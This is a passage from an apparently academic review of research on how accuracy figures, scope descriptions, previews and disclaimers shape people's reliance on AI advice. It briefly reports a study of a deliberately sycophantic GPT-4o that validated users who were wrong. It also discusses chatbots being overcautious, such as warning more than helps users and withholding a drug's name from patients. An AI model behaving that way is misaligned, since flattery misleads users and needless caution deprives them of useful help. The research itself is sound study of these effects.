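Early research on this kind of information often focused on user satisfaction rather than reliance. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) asked whether people would be happier with a flawed product if they knew about its flaws in advance. They built an imitation of Microsoft's Outlook inbox with an assistant that highlighted sentences it classified as meeting requests. Clicking on a highlight added the meeting to the calendar. In pretests, people expected such an assistant to be right about 75 per cent of the time, so the researchers set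 its accuracy at 50 per cent so that it would disappoint most participants.

The study tested three techniques, each on a screen that people saw before using the assistant. The accuracy indicator was a half-filled gauge labelled 50 per cent. The example-based explanation showed four sentences, ranging from a clear meeting request to an ordinary remark, with the assistant's rating of each. One rating was arguably wrong, because the assistant classed "Can we discuss in the morning?" as probably not a request. The third technique was a slider that let people choose between fewer detections, with more missed requests, and more detections, with more false alarms.

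The first study recruited 150 people, of whom 116 passed an attention check, and measured only their expectations. Those who saw the accuracy indicator expected the assistant to be right about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent among those who did not. Even those who saw the indicator expected far higher accuracy than the 50 per cent they had just read. The examples made people feel they understood the assistant better (5.90 against 5.44 on a seven-point scale), and the slider made them feel more in control (5.62 against 4.67).

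The second study recruited 400 people and kept 325, each of whom dealt with 20 emails using one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions handled ten emails correctly but made different errors. One rarely raised a false alarm but missed 8 of 13 real meeting requests, while the other missed only 2 of 7 but wrongly highlighted 8 emails. People judged the version with many false alarms to be more accurate (about 71 per cent against 58) and accepted it more readily (5.65 against 5.12 on a seven-point scale). Kocielnik and colleagues had expected people to prefer the version with few false alarms, as many practitioners believed they would. The researchers suggest that users can easily ignore a wrong highlight but have to schedule a missed meeting by hand. By their counts, the version with few false alarms also came with more real requests, so its users had more meetings to deal with.

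The three techniques helped only with the less popular version of the assistant, which missed many requests. Average acceptance of that version was 5.23 with one of the techniques and 4.56 without. For the other version, it was 5.57 with a technique and 6.02 without, but this difference was not significant and disappeared once the researchers allowed for people's initial attitudes. The slider had the clearest effect, even though moving it seems not to have changed how the assistant worked, since the researchers assigned the versions at random.

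The study calculated acceptance as the average of five ratings, such as whether people found the assistant helpful and would recommend it. These ratings measure attitudes and intentions, not whether people followed the right highlights and ignored the wrong ones. The techniques made no significant difference to how accurately or quickly people handled the emails. The findings could help a company keep its customers, but they are not evidence that people relied on the assistant appropriately.

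The accuracy figure could hardly have produced appropriate reliance anyway, as the counts for the two versions show.

| Version (both 50% accurate) | Highlighted emails that contain a request | Unhighlighted emails that contain none |
|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Few missed requests | 5 of 13 (38%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |

Users of the first version should generally trust the highlights and read the remaining emails carefully, while users of the second should check the highlights and can skim the rest. The 50 per cent figure is true of both versions, so it doesn't help users decide which approach to take. Telling users of the first version that it "misses more than half of all meeting requests" would have helped them decide.

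### Stated and observed accuracy

Accuracy figures change how often people follow advice. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports a two-stage experiment in which a model advised 1,994 people as they predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Some read that the model had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of the time on earlier data, and others saw no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. The researchers did this without deception by building four models with those accuracies and choosing 40 cases on which all four agreed.

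People who had read that the model was 90 or 95 per cent accurate switched to its answer more often than people who had read 60 or 70 per cent or had been given no figure. After 20 predictions, everyone saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80 per cent. The stated accuracy still affected switching over the next 20 predictions, but it accounted for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation, compared with about 6 per cent before the scores appeared. A bonus of 10 cents for each right answer had no detectable effect.

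Two further experiments varied the score that people saw halfway through. In the first, Yin and colleagues told 757 new participants that the model's accuracy was either 60 or 90 per cent. When the model scored 100 per cent, people who had read the higher figure continued to follow the model more. When it scored 55 per cent, the stated figure no longer made a detectable difference. The second experiment, with another 1,042 people, used stated figures of 50 and 90 per cent, and the stated figure still made a difference after a score of 55 per cent. The observed score affected how much people followed the model, whichever figure they had read. Seeing how a model performs therefore weakens the effect of its stated accuracy but does not always remove it.

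A single accuracy figure applies equally to every prediction, so it can change how much people follow the model but cannot help them decide which predictions to follow. Whether more reliance is good then depends on whether the person or the model is better at the task. Only 68 of the 1,994 people in the first experiment did at least as well as the model on the first 20 cases. Nearly everyone else would have gained by following it every time, but the figure of 60 per cent, though true, gave those who read it too little reason to do so. Users can just as easily rely on a model too much, because it may do well on its developers' test data and badly on the questions they bring, and a user who has only the stated figure cannot tell.

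People seem to judge a model's score against their own. After the halfway screen, all ten groups in the first experiment agreed with the model more often, including those who had read 95 per cent and then learned that it had scored only 80. Yin and colleagues think this was most likely because most people had just learned that they had done worse than the model. This analysis was exploratory, however, and people who had read 90 per cent and then saw a score of 55 did not clearly follow the model more, even if their own score was lower still. Comparing the two scores is sensible, because the 84 per cent in the tax example is useful only to someone who knows that she would get 70 per cent alone. The researchers suggest having people try the task themselves before they use a model, so that they know their own ability.

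*Misplaced Trust* (2020) observed that other researchers had proposed giving users information about a model and its performance, but that nobody had conclusively shown whether this helped, or whom. A recent experiment suggests that accuracy figures can help people choose between advisers. In *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts, and "human-in-the-loop" systems, which combine an algorithm's output with human judgment. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. When the researchers stated each source's accuracy, participants used advice from all three kinds more, and used advice from the more accurate sources most.

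In this study, explicit figures changed behaviour, but a general belief that one kind of adviser was better did not. It is appropriate for someone choosing between two chatbots to rely on such figures. Once she has chosen, she has only a single figure that covers all of the chatbot's answers, as Yin's participants did.

### Describing where a system fails

To help users choose between answers, a designer has to break the overall figure down by type of case. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested behaviour descriptions, which are short statements of how a system performs on a particular kind of case. For example, a spam filter might come with the statement that it wrongly flags marketing emails 53 per cent of the time. Even when developers know about a fault, users may have to live with it for some time, because retraining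 a model can require a lot of new data and often causes new failures elsewhere.

The researchers recruited 225 people for three tasks: telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, classifying satellite images, and identifying birds. Each person judged 30 items. One group worked alone, another saw the answers of a simulated AI system, and the third saw the same answers along with behaviour descriptions. The simulated system was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items from one weak category and one of five from another. In the review task, the weak categories were reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Everyone who used the system read that it was 90 per cent accurate, although it was right on only 73 per cent of the 30 items. The third group also saw a behaviour description beside each item from a weak category, such as "the model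 is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

The description helped most clearly with two similar woodpeckers, the red-bellied and the red-headed, which the system usually confused. People working alone could generally tell them apart. People who saw the system's answer without the description did significantly worse, apparently because they trusted the answer over their own judgment. Those who also saw the description did about as well as people working alone. They rejected bad advice that they would otherwise have followed, which is what a scope statement should help people do.

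The overall results were weaker. People who had both the system and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by roughly 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds, but they did not significantly outperform people who had the system without descriptions on either task. On satellite images, no group did significantly better than another. People could classify about 90 per cent of these images correctly without help, so they caught most of the system's mistakes without descriptions. With only 25 people in each group before exclusions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

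In the review task, the descriptions did not improve accuracy on either weak category. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people knew the system was probably wrong but not whether to override it. Yet every review was either genuine or fake, so reversing the system's answer wherever the note gave its accuracy as 20 per cent would have been right 80 per cent of the time. A participant who reversed the system's answer on every labelled review and followed it on the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87 per cent, but average accuracy in every group stayed below the system's own 73 per cent. Perhaps people did not work out what the percentage implied, or were unwilling to call a review fake just because a label suggested it. An instruction to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than a number.

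Cabrera and colleagues also report that people given descriptions relied on the system more for ordinary items, where it was nearly always right. Knowing that errors are confined to certain categories may make a system seem more dependable elsewhere. If so, scope information would reduce under-reliance as well as over-reliance. The researchers call the increased reliance on ordinary items the more consistent of the two effects, but here too the difference from people who had the system alone was not statistically significant. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not differ significantly between the two groups either, even where behaviour did.

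The experimenters had placed each note beside the items it applied to, which is the ideal case of s = 1 and f = 0 in the tax example. A user who reads a scope statement once, before starting, must remember it and recognise the cases it covers. The researchers therefore recommend short descriptions that suggest what to do and cover only common or serious failures, because people start to ignore messages that appear constantly.

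A similar approach might help users of chatbots. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggests that users already act on guesses about scope, and accurate information could replace some of those guesses. This information is harder to produce for a chatbot than for a bird classifier. A bird classifier has a fixed list of birds, and its developers can count its errors on each, but people ask a chatbot about almost anything, in any wording. A chatbot's versatility can also create what Ibrahim and colleagues call an "illusion of universal competence".

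### Why benchmark scores make poor scope statements

For most chatbots, the closest thing to scope information is a set of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key, and a developer may report, for example, that a model passes medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested whether such scores predict how well members of the public do with a chatbot's help.

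A study led from Oxford randomly divided 1,298 people in Britain into four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants imagined themselves in one of ten medical situations, such as being a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They then chose a course of action, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each situation and listed the relevant conditions.

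The researchers also gave the full text of each situation directly to the models. The table shows how often each model, working alone, named at least one relevant condition and chose the right course of action. The last column shows how often the model mentioned a relevant condition when a participant described the situation.

| Model | Alone: relevant condition | Alone: right action | In conversation: relevant condition |
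|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

No single accuracy figure describes how well these models perform, even when they are tested without users. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions but the worst at choosing what to do. Someone who read that it was 99 per cent accurate on medical cases would probably trust its advice on whether to call an ambulance, which was wrong about half the time.

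The results were far worse with users. Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group. Participants who used a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent of cases, about the same as the control group.

Information went missing at two points. First, users often left out details the models needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the user supplied more later. Second, users often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Participants' final lists were hardly better, at 38.7 per cent. The models were also inconsistent. When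 two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, a model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

An exam question avoids both problems. Its writer knows which facts matter and includes all those needed for the answer, and the model's choice is the final answer, so nobody has to interpret it. To check how much this matters, Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on the exam questions about a situation while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got that situation right.

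Replacing the participants with a language model playing the patient did not solve the problem either. The simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3 per cent of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent. Their results only weakly predicted which situations real people found hard when choosing an action, and did not predict which ones they found hard when naming conditions.

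Participants in the study took part between August and October 2024, using models from that year, so the percentages may not describe current chatbots. Newer models may ask better questions or give clearer advice. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether their users will also do better. Developers can still use benchmarks to compare what models know, but the scores don't measure how likely a user is to do well with a model's help.

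A better scope statement would report results from people like the user, doing the task she has in mind. For a medical chatbot, it might give the share of members of the public who chose the right course of action after describing a sudden headache to it, and the share who did so using a search engine. Without the search engine figure, she cannot tell whether the chatbot is worth consulting. Developers would have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the model, because an update can change which tasks it gets wrong.

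### Previews of answers and actions

A preview shows what a system is about to do with a particular request, unlike the information discussed so far, which describes how the system usually performs. Designers have become interested in previews because users of language models often find it hard to imagine what a request will produce. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) name this difficulty in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*. Each button on a calculator has a fixed function, but a ChatGPT user has to work out what she wants, how to ask for it, and what the model is likely to produce. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds the gulf of envisioning to Norman's gulfs of execution and evaluation, and suggests narrowing it with interfaces that make requests easier to compose and models that understand users better.

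Min and Xia propose showing users a preview of the answer. In their chat prototype, the preview includes an outline and a map of the answer's length, and the user can edit both directly. She can delete a subtopic she doesn't need or drag the edge of the map to see more detail. If an ambiguous word in her request has led to an outline on the wrong subject, she can clarify it before the model writes the answer.

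Their other designs apply the idea to different products. In a document editor, a slider that makes text more formal would show sample phrases as the user moves it, so she can see how formal each setting is. On a shopping site, someone who asks to see only linen-textured sofas would first see whether the software will filter the current list, run a new search or build a new page. An agent looking for basketball tickets would show its next click and mark the part of the page it is reading, and the user could adjust the marked area.

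An outline shown before an answer lets a user check whether the model has understood her question, but gives little indication of whether the answer will be true. An answer about a drug might have a sensible outline (uses, dosage, side effects) and still state the wrong dose. A good outline might even make her more confident in a wrong answer, much as fluent text does. A preview of an agent's next action can show the error itself. If the cursor is about to select a ticket for the wrong date, an attentive user can notice the mistake and stop the agent. That would be appropriate reliance at the level of a single action, and it does not require knowing how often the agent is wrong.

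Min and Xia ran no user tests, so it is unknown whether people would notice a wrong action in a preview or would stop looking after the first twenty correct ones. A test would need to include some wrong actions and count how many of them people stopped and how many correct actions they interrupted.

In *Foresee*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system that adds previews to augmented-reality guidance, where instructions for a procedure appear over the user's view of the world. Besides the next step, the system generates images and video of several steps ahead, of alternative methods, and of what would follow if the user departed from the instructions. They compared it with plain augmented-reality guidance and with guidance that added generated video, in a study of 24 people that covered digital painting, a game and cocktail making. They looked at how people carried out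 the task, what they understood afterwards and how they used the previews, which is separate from whether previews help people catch bad instructions.

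## Disclaimers and risk warnings

ChatGPT, Gemini and similar chatbots usually display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" near the text box. A user who thought chatbots were always right learns otherwise, but the line doesn't help anyone identify which answers are wrong, because it appears under right and wrong answers alike.

The tax chatbot shows what such a warning can cost. Its user's accuracy was 84 + 6s − 20f per cent, where *s* and *f* are the shares of outside-scope and inside-scope questions that she answers herself. A disclaimer gives her no means of telling the two kinds apart, so the two shares rise together. With s = f, the formula becomes:

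Accuracy (per cent) = 84 − 14s

Suppose a user answers 70 per cent of questions correctly alone and 84 per cent when she follows a chatbot's advice. If a warning makes her ignore a random half of the advice, her accuracy falls to 77 per cent. If it makes her stop using the chatbot, her accuracy falls to 70 per cent. Ignoring advice indiscriminately would raise her accuracy only if the chatbot were less accurate than she is.

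She could also respond by checking the advice. Suppose she looks up a random half of the answers in the official guidance and always finds the right one there. She then corrects, on average, 8 of the chatbot's 16 errors and gets 92 per cent right. The value of a disclaimer therefore depends heavily on whether people follow less of the advice or check more of it.

### Medical disclaimers in model outputs

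Some models also include disclaimers in their answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often this happens with medical questions. They collected 500 questions of the kind patients type into search engines and asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each question three times. They searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3 per cent of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4 per cent from the 2023 models, 7.5 per cent from the 2024 models and 0.97 per cent from the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 produced none.

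The figure for the start of this decline comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added a disclaimer to 80.7 per cent of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3 per cent of those about drug safety and interactions. Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from that year, added disclaimers to between 26 and 69 per cent of its answers, depending on the type of image.

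*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is a newer count that covers only mental health. The researchers gave 41 models 19 case descriptions, each in three versions, as a clinician, a relative and the patient might write it. Of the 35,055 answers, 11 per cent contained a disclaimer of the kind Sharma and colleagues looked for. Twenty-one of the models added one to fewer than 2 per cent of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus added one to 91 per cent. The rates showed no clear pattern by developer or model generation.

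The two counts don't form a single trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo is in both, and its rate on mental health questions was 80.7 per cent in the first but between 4 and 24 per cent in the second, depending on who seemed to be asking. The choice of questions and the counting method evidently matter a great deal. Both teams queried the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so neither count includes the fixed line that a chat product displays.

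Models much more often advise people to see a professional, which Sharma and colleagues deliberately left out of their count. Flathers and colleagues found this advice in 85 per cent of answers overall, with 95 per cent when a patient or relative seemed to be asking and 66 per cent when a clinician did. A language model classified the answers. Human coders who read a sample of 200 found such advice in 74 per cent, compared with the model's 85, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. Advice to see a psychiatrist at least gives readers something to do, but when 95 per cent of answers to patients and relatives include it, it is nearly as uniform as a disclaimer and does little to show readers when they urgently need a psychiatrist.

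### A classroom test

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, but they did not test how readers respond to one. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this, run in a database course at a Canadian university in March and April 2024. The researchers gave students a tutor built on GPT-4 to help with an assignment, which 199 of them completed. The tutor ended its replies to some students, chosen at random, with a reminder to check the information. All the students answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help.

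The tutor handled that question badly. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising their answers, but their confidence in them rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't see it, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The group that saw the disclaimer also changed slightly fewer answers, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

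Bo, Kumar and colleagues concluded that disclaimers may effectively reduce over-reliance. But the advice was mostly poor, so following less of it would have helped students whatever their reason, and the experiment cannot distinguish better judgment from a general drop in reliance. The one hint of closer engagement was that students who saw the disclaimer wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22 (p = 0.03). They may have been adding details or questioning the tutor's answers.

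The experiment also varied what students read beforehand. Some read the tutor's full instructions, some read a summary of its goals and restrictions, and the rest read an unrelated text. Reading the summary made students expect more help, and their ratings of the tutor's helpfulness fell further after they used it (by 1.28 points, against 0.83 for the others). Students who read the full instructions gained less confidence in their revised answers than those who read the unrelated text, which was an improvement because the advice was bad. Neither the instructions nor the summary prevented the loss of marks.

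### Three interventions compared

Two of the same researchers went on to test nearly the same disclaimer with advice that was good as often as bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson recruited 400 people, of whom 397 passed the attention checks, and gave each of them two law-school admission questions and two jars of beans to estimate. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned them to four versions of the advice:

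- The control group saw a recommended answer with a short explanation.
- The disclaimer group saw the same text followed by a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- The uncertainty-highlighting group saw the same text with some words marked in red or pink. These were words to which the model had assigned a low probability as it wrote.
- The implicit-answer group saw the reasoning without the answer and had to draw the conclusion, or finish the calculation, themselves.

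The table gives RLR (the share of helpful advice followed), RSR (the share of unhelpful advice rejected) and ARR (the appropriate reliance ratio). For the jars, any move towards the advice counts as following it. The last column applies the rates to 100 helpful and 100 unhelpful pieces of advice.

| Task and version | RLR | RSR | ARR | Correct decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission test: control | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 110 |
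| Admission test: disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 | 127 |
| Admission test: highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 114 |
| Admission test: implicit answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 121 |
| Jars: control | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 106 |
| Jars: disclaimer | 0.91 | 0.22 | 1.17 | 113 |
| Jars: highlighting | 0.93 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 116 |
| Jars: implicit answer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 1.18 | 110 |

On the admission test, the disclaimer group followed more of the helpful advice and less of the unhelpful advice than the control group. This is surprising because the disclaimer was the same whether the advice was helpful or unhelpful. The rise in ARR from 1.17 to 1.62 was the only statistically significant improvement in ARR in the experiment (p = .04). Highlighting and implicit answers made people reject more unhelpful advice (p = .01 and p = .002), but they also seemed to make people follow less of the helpful advice,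 and the gains in ARR could be due to chance.

The disclaimer result is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared three interventions with the control group on two tasks and did not correct for the number of tests, which their preregistered plan allowed. If no intervention had an effect, six independent tests would still give at least one p-value below .05 about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶ = 26 per cent). The disclaimer did not significantly raise ARR on the jars, however strictly the researchers defined reliance. No intervention significantly changed the number of right answers on the admission test. Across all groups, people got 36.0 per cent right alone and 46.1 per cent with advice. They would have got 62.1 per cent right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and GPT-4o's.

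It is also unclear how the disclaimer would have worked. People who saw it spent about as long on the advice as the control group, though they should have taken longer if it had prompted them to check the reasoning. The implicit-answer group did take longer, nearly twice as long on the jars relative to the time for their first estimate. Many in that group apparently decided that finishing the calculation was not worth the trouble, and the share of helpful advice the group used fell from 91 to 67 per cent (p < .001). Highlighting lowered people's ratings of the advice on every question. Participants had not been told that the colours reflected the probability of individual words, which is different from the probability that the answer is right.

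On the admission test, people's confidence rose more, on average, after they took bad advice or rejected good advice than after they made the right choice (p = .02 across all groups). Within single groups, this pattern was significant only with highlighting. Among people who had followed the advice, only the disclaimer group's confidence rose significantly less when the advice was unhelpful (p = .04). This effect would be valuable if it held up, since people who are less sure are more likely to check again, but it too appeared on only one of the two tasks.

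### Warnings that explain the risks

A longer warning can describe what goes wrong and why. Zhou, Tu and colleagues compared this approach with the usual one-line disclaimer in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a preregistered experiment on health information. Of 540 people recruited in the United States, 500 passed the attention check. The 116 in the baseline group saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat window. The other 384 first worked through a set of cards, each of which named a risk, explained it and showed a health conversation in which it occurred. They had to spend at least five seconds on each card before rating its importance and moving on.

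The cards came in four versions. They described the risks of language models either in general or when used for health, and half of the versions included further cards explaining the mechanisms, such as how a model generates text from probabilities. All participants then watched the same five scripted conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2 on topics including diabetes, loneliness and arthritis. Finally, they used five-point scales to rate their trust in language models for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use them.

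| | Disclaimer only | Risk cards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.13 | 2.73 | d = −0.45 (p < .001) |
| Confidence in deciding when to rely | 3.97 | 3.85 | d = −0.14 (p = .227) |

The cards lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation. Health-specific cards lowered it by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than general ones (*d* = −0.26, p = .021). Explaining the mechanisms had no clear additional effect (p = .071). No version of the cards made people feel surer about when to rely on a model, although Zhou and colleagues had predicted that knowing the risks would do so. Many participants wrote that they would now verify important information, but few wrote what they would verify or how.

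The results varied with AI literacy, which Zhou and colleagues measured with two questions, one on what a language model is and one on how to treat its output. In the baseline group, the lowest scorers trusted the models most and were surest that they knew when to rely on them. The cards lowered trust most among low scorers, bringing it closer to that of higher scorers. Confidence in deciding when to rely on the models rose only among high scorers, and it fell among people who said they disliked thinking hard. These analyses were exploratory, and the literacy test was very short.

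The cards' effects also varied with the task. For each of five uses, participants rated how comfortable they would be using a language model and using an ordinary search. The cards shifted preferences towards search for medical questions (d = −0.29) and for help with living with an impairment (d = −0.30). A similar shift for therapeutic support was not quite statistically significant, and preferences did not detectably change for advice on healthy living or for emotional companionship. Companionship was the only use for which people preferred a language model to search, with or without the cards. A warning about false statements may matter little to someone who mainly wants to be listened to.

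Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a corrective for miscalibrated trust. This assumes that people with high scores had the right attitudes, which the experiment did not test. It measured neither reliance nor whether anyone's confidence was justified, so people who saw the cards might reject good and bad answers equally. Every group saw a warning, so the results do not show what the one-line disclaimer does by itself. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, an icon with a similar message did not lower trust.

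Another large experiment found that a warning can change what people think of a chatbot without weakening its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. One group saw no banner above the chat. The others saw a banner with one of three messages: that the chatbot was an AI, that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

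The first banner had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings slightly lowered trust, perceived objectivity and willingness to return, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw them were about as convinced that they had been in the right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to apologise or put things right. The experiment cannot rule out a small benefit. For the shorter explicit warning, the margin of error includes a reduction of up to 0.19 standard deviations in how convinced people were that they had been in the right, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may assume such a warning applies to others, or that feeling understood, which the banners did not reduce, may affect people in ways a warning doesn't counteract.

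A disclaimer might even raise trust if readers take it as a sign of honesty. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports an exploratory survey in which some of the 52 respondents described disclaimers this way, but the survey is too small to show how common the reaction is. It does show that people's own reports can be a poor guide to a disclaimer's effect. Respondents rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them at an average of 3.26 out of 5 for texts with a banner at the top, and 3.12 for texts that had no disclaimer.

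### Habituation

In all of these experiments, people encountered the warning during a single session or assignment. Regular chatbot users see the same warning hundreds of times, and people respond less and less to a repeated stimulus, a process called habituation. The best evidence on warnings comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) first tracked people's eye movements and brain activity over five days. Attention to repeated warnings fell within each day and from one day to the next, though it partly recovered overnight.

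The researchers then tested behaviour for three weeks. Participants installed apps from an online store every weekday and saw a list of permissions before each installation, which meant fewer than five lists a day. The researchers had told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos. At first, participants refused 87 per cent of the dangerous apps. By the end, those who always saw the list in the same design refused 55 per cent, and those who saw it in changing colours and animations refused 76 per cent.

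People stopped paying attention to those lists even though about a third of them contained a dangerous permission. A chatbot's disclaimer never changes, so a regular user misses nothing by ignoring it. Changing its colour might hold her attention for longer, but she already knows what it says. Bo, Wan and Anderson acknowledge that their disclaimer, which each participant saw four times, might work best for new or occasional users.

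Habituation can have more than one cause. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compares two explanations for why clinicians override computer alerts, using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. One is overload, in which clinicians miss useful alerts among too many uninformative ones. The other is desensitization, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the longer it has been in use. For every additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months.

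The evidence therefore supports the overload explanation, though it is correlational, and clinicians who receive more reminders may differ in other ways. It suggests that a warning can keep its effect for a long time if it appears rarely and is usually relevant, unlike a notice under every answer.

### Warning only when the risk is high

Hospitals have tried showing fewer alerts. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75 per cent and improved acceptance.

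For the tax chatbot, a selective warning would work like a scope statement that appears when it applies. Suppose the warning appears on 75 per cent of the questions outside the chatbot's scope and 10 per cent of those inside, and the user answers the flagged questions herself. Her accuracy is then 84 + 6 × 0.75 − 20 × 0.10 = 86.5 per cent, compared with 77 per cent when a constant warning makes her set aside half the advice. The detector behind the warning has to be fairly good, because in this example the warning improves her accuracy only if it appears more than 3.3 times (20 ÷ 6) as often on outside-scope questions as on inside-scope ones. If she looks up the flagged answers instead, false alarms only take up her time.

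High risk can mean that an error is likely or that it would be serious, and proposals differ on which should trigger a warning. Bo, Wan and Anderson mention showing disclaimers only when error rates are particularly high. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to reflect both how serious the case is and how likely the user is to misunderstand. They found that some image models already did something similar. GPT-4 Turbo added a disclaimer to 34 per cent of its answers about mammograms overall and to 52 per cent of those about images highly suggestive of cancer. A warning based only on seriousness shows users when checking matters most, but it is not evidence that the answer is wrong. Either kind of selective warning could also make answers without one look vetted, though none of these experiments measured that effect.

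### Protection for the user or for the provider

The case for general warnings is that they are easy to add and that many people start out trusting chatbots too much. A developer can add a line of text in minutes, while making the model more accurate may take months. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most, and the cards affected them most. Bo, Kumar and colleagues recommend disclaimers to designers as a low-effort way to reduce over-reliance.

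Counting right answers can also undervalue caution, because some errors do more harm than others. In the earlier example, a warning led users to reject ten more unhelpful pieces of advice and twelve more helpful ones. That is a net loss if both mistakes are equally harmful, but a net gain if following bad advice does more than 1.2 times the harm of rejecting good advice, as it plausibly does for questions about drug doses.

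Critics can reply that the provider gains from a warning even if the user does not. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a study of patients' conversations with a health chatbot, observes that safety measures protect users and limit the developer's legal exposure. Neither aim discourages a chatbot from recommending diagnostic tests, because patients and the health system bear the cost. The chatbot was accordingly very cautious about medication but readily encouraged testing. Six widely used models showed the same pattern when given the same opening messages, though their share of clean recommendations for medication ranged from 10 to 56 per cent.

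Developers can be blamed when users follow bad advice but hardly ever when users ignore good advice, so they have a reason to warn more than is good for users. Caution may also change what advice users receive. When Flathers and colleagues asked an open question about treating binge-eating disorder, the models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved for it in the United States, in 92 per cent of answers to clinicians and 18 per cent of answers to patients. Withholding a drug's name from patients may be prudent, but patients who never hear of the drug can't ask their doctors about it.

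A disclaimer also leaves users to check the advice themselves. Several students in the classroom experiment objected to this and asked for citations or links to the course material. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". The guarantee may have been too much to ask for, but wanting something to check against was reasonable. If a tax chatbot warned "this threshold changes every April" and named the official page that lists it, users would know what to check and where, and the warning would protect the provider at least as well as a general disclaimer.

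## Expressed uncertainty and refusals in individual answers

A phrase such as "I'm not sure" can mark the answers a user should doubt because, unlike a disclaimer repeated under every answer, it can appear in only some of them. For this to work, the model's confidence must be lower when it is wrong, the wording must reflect that confidence, and the reader must notice the wording and respond sensibly. Experiments have found that information is lost at each step.

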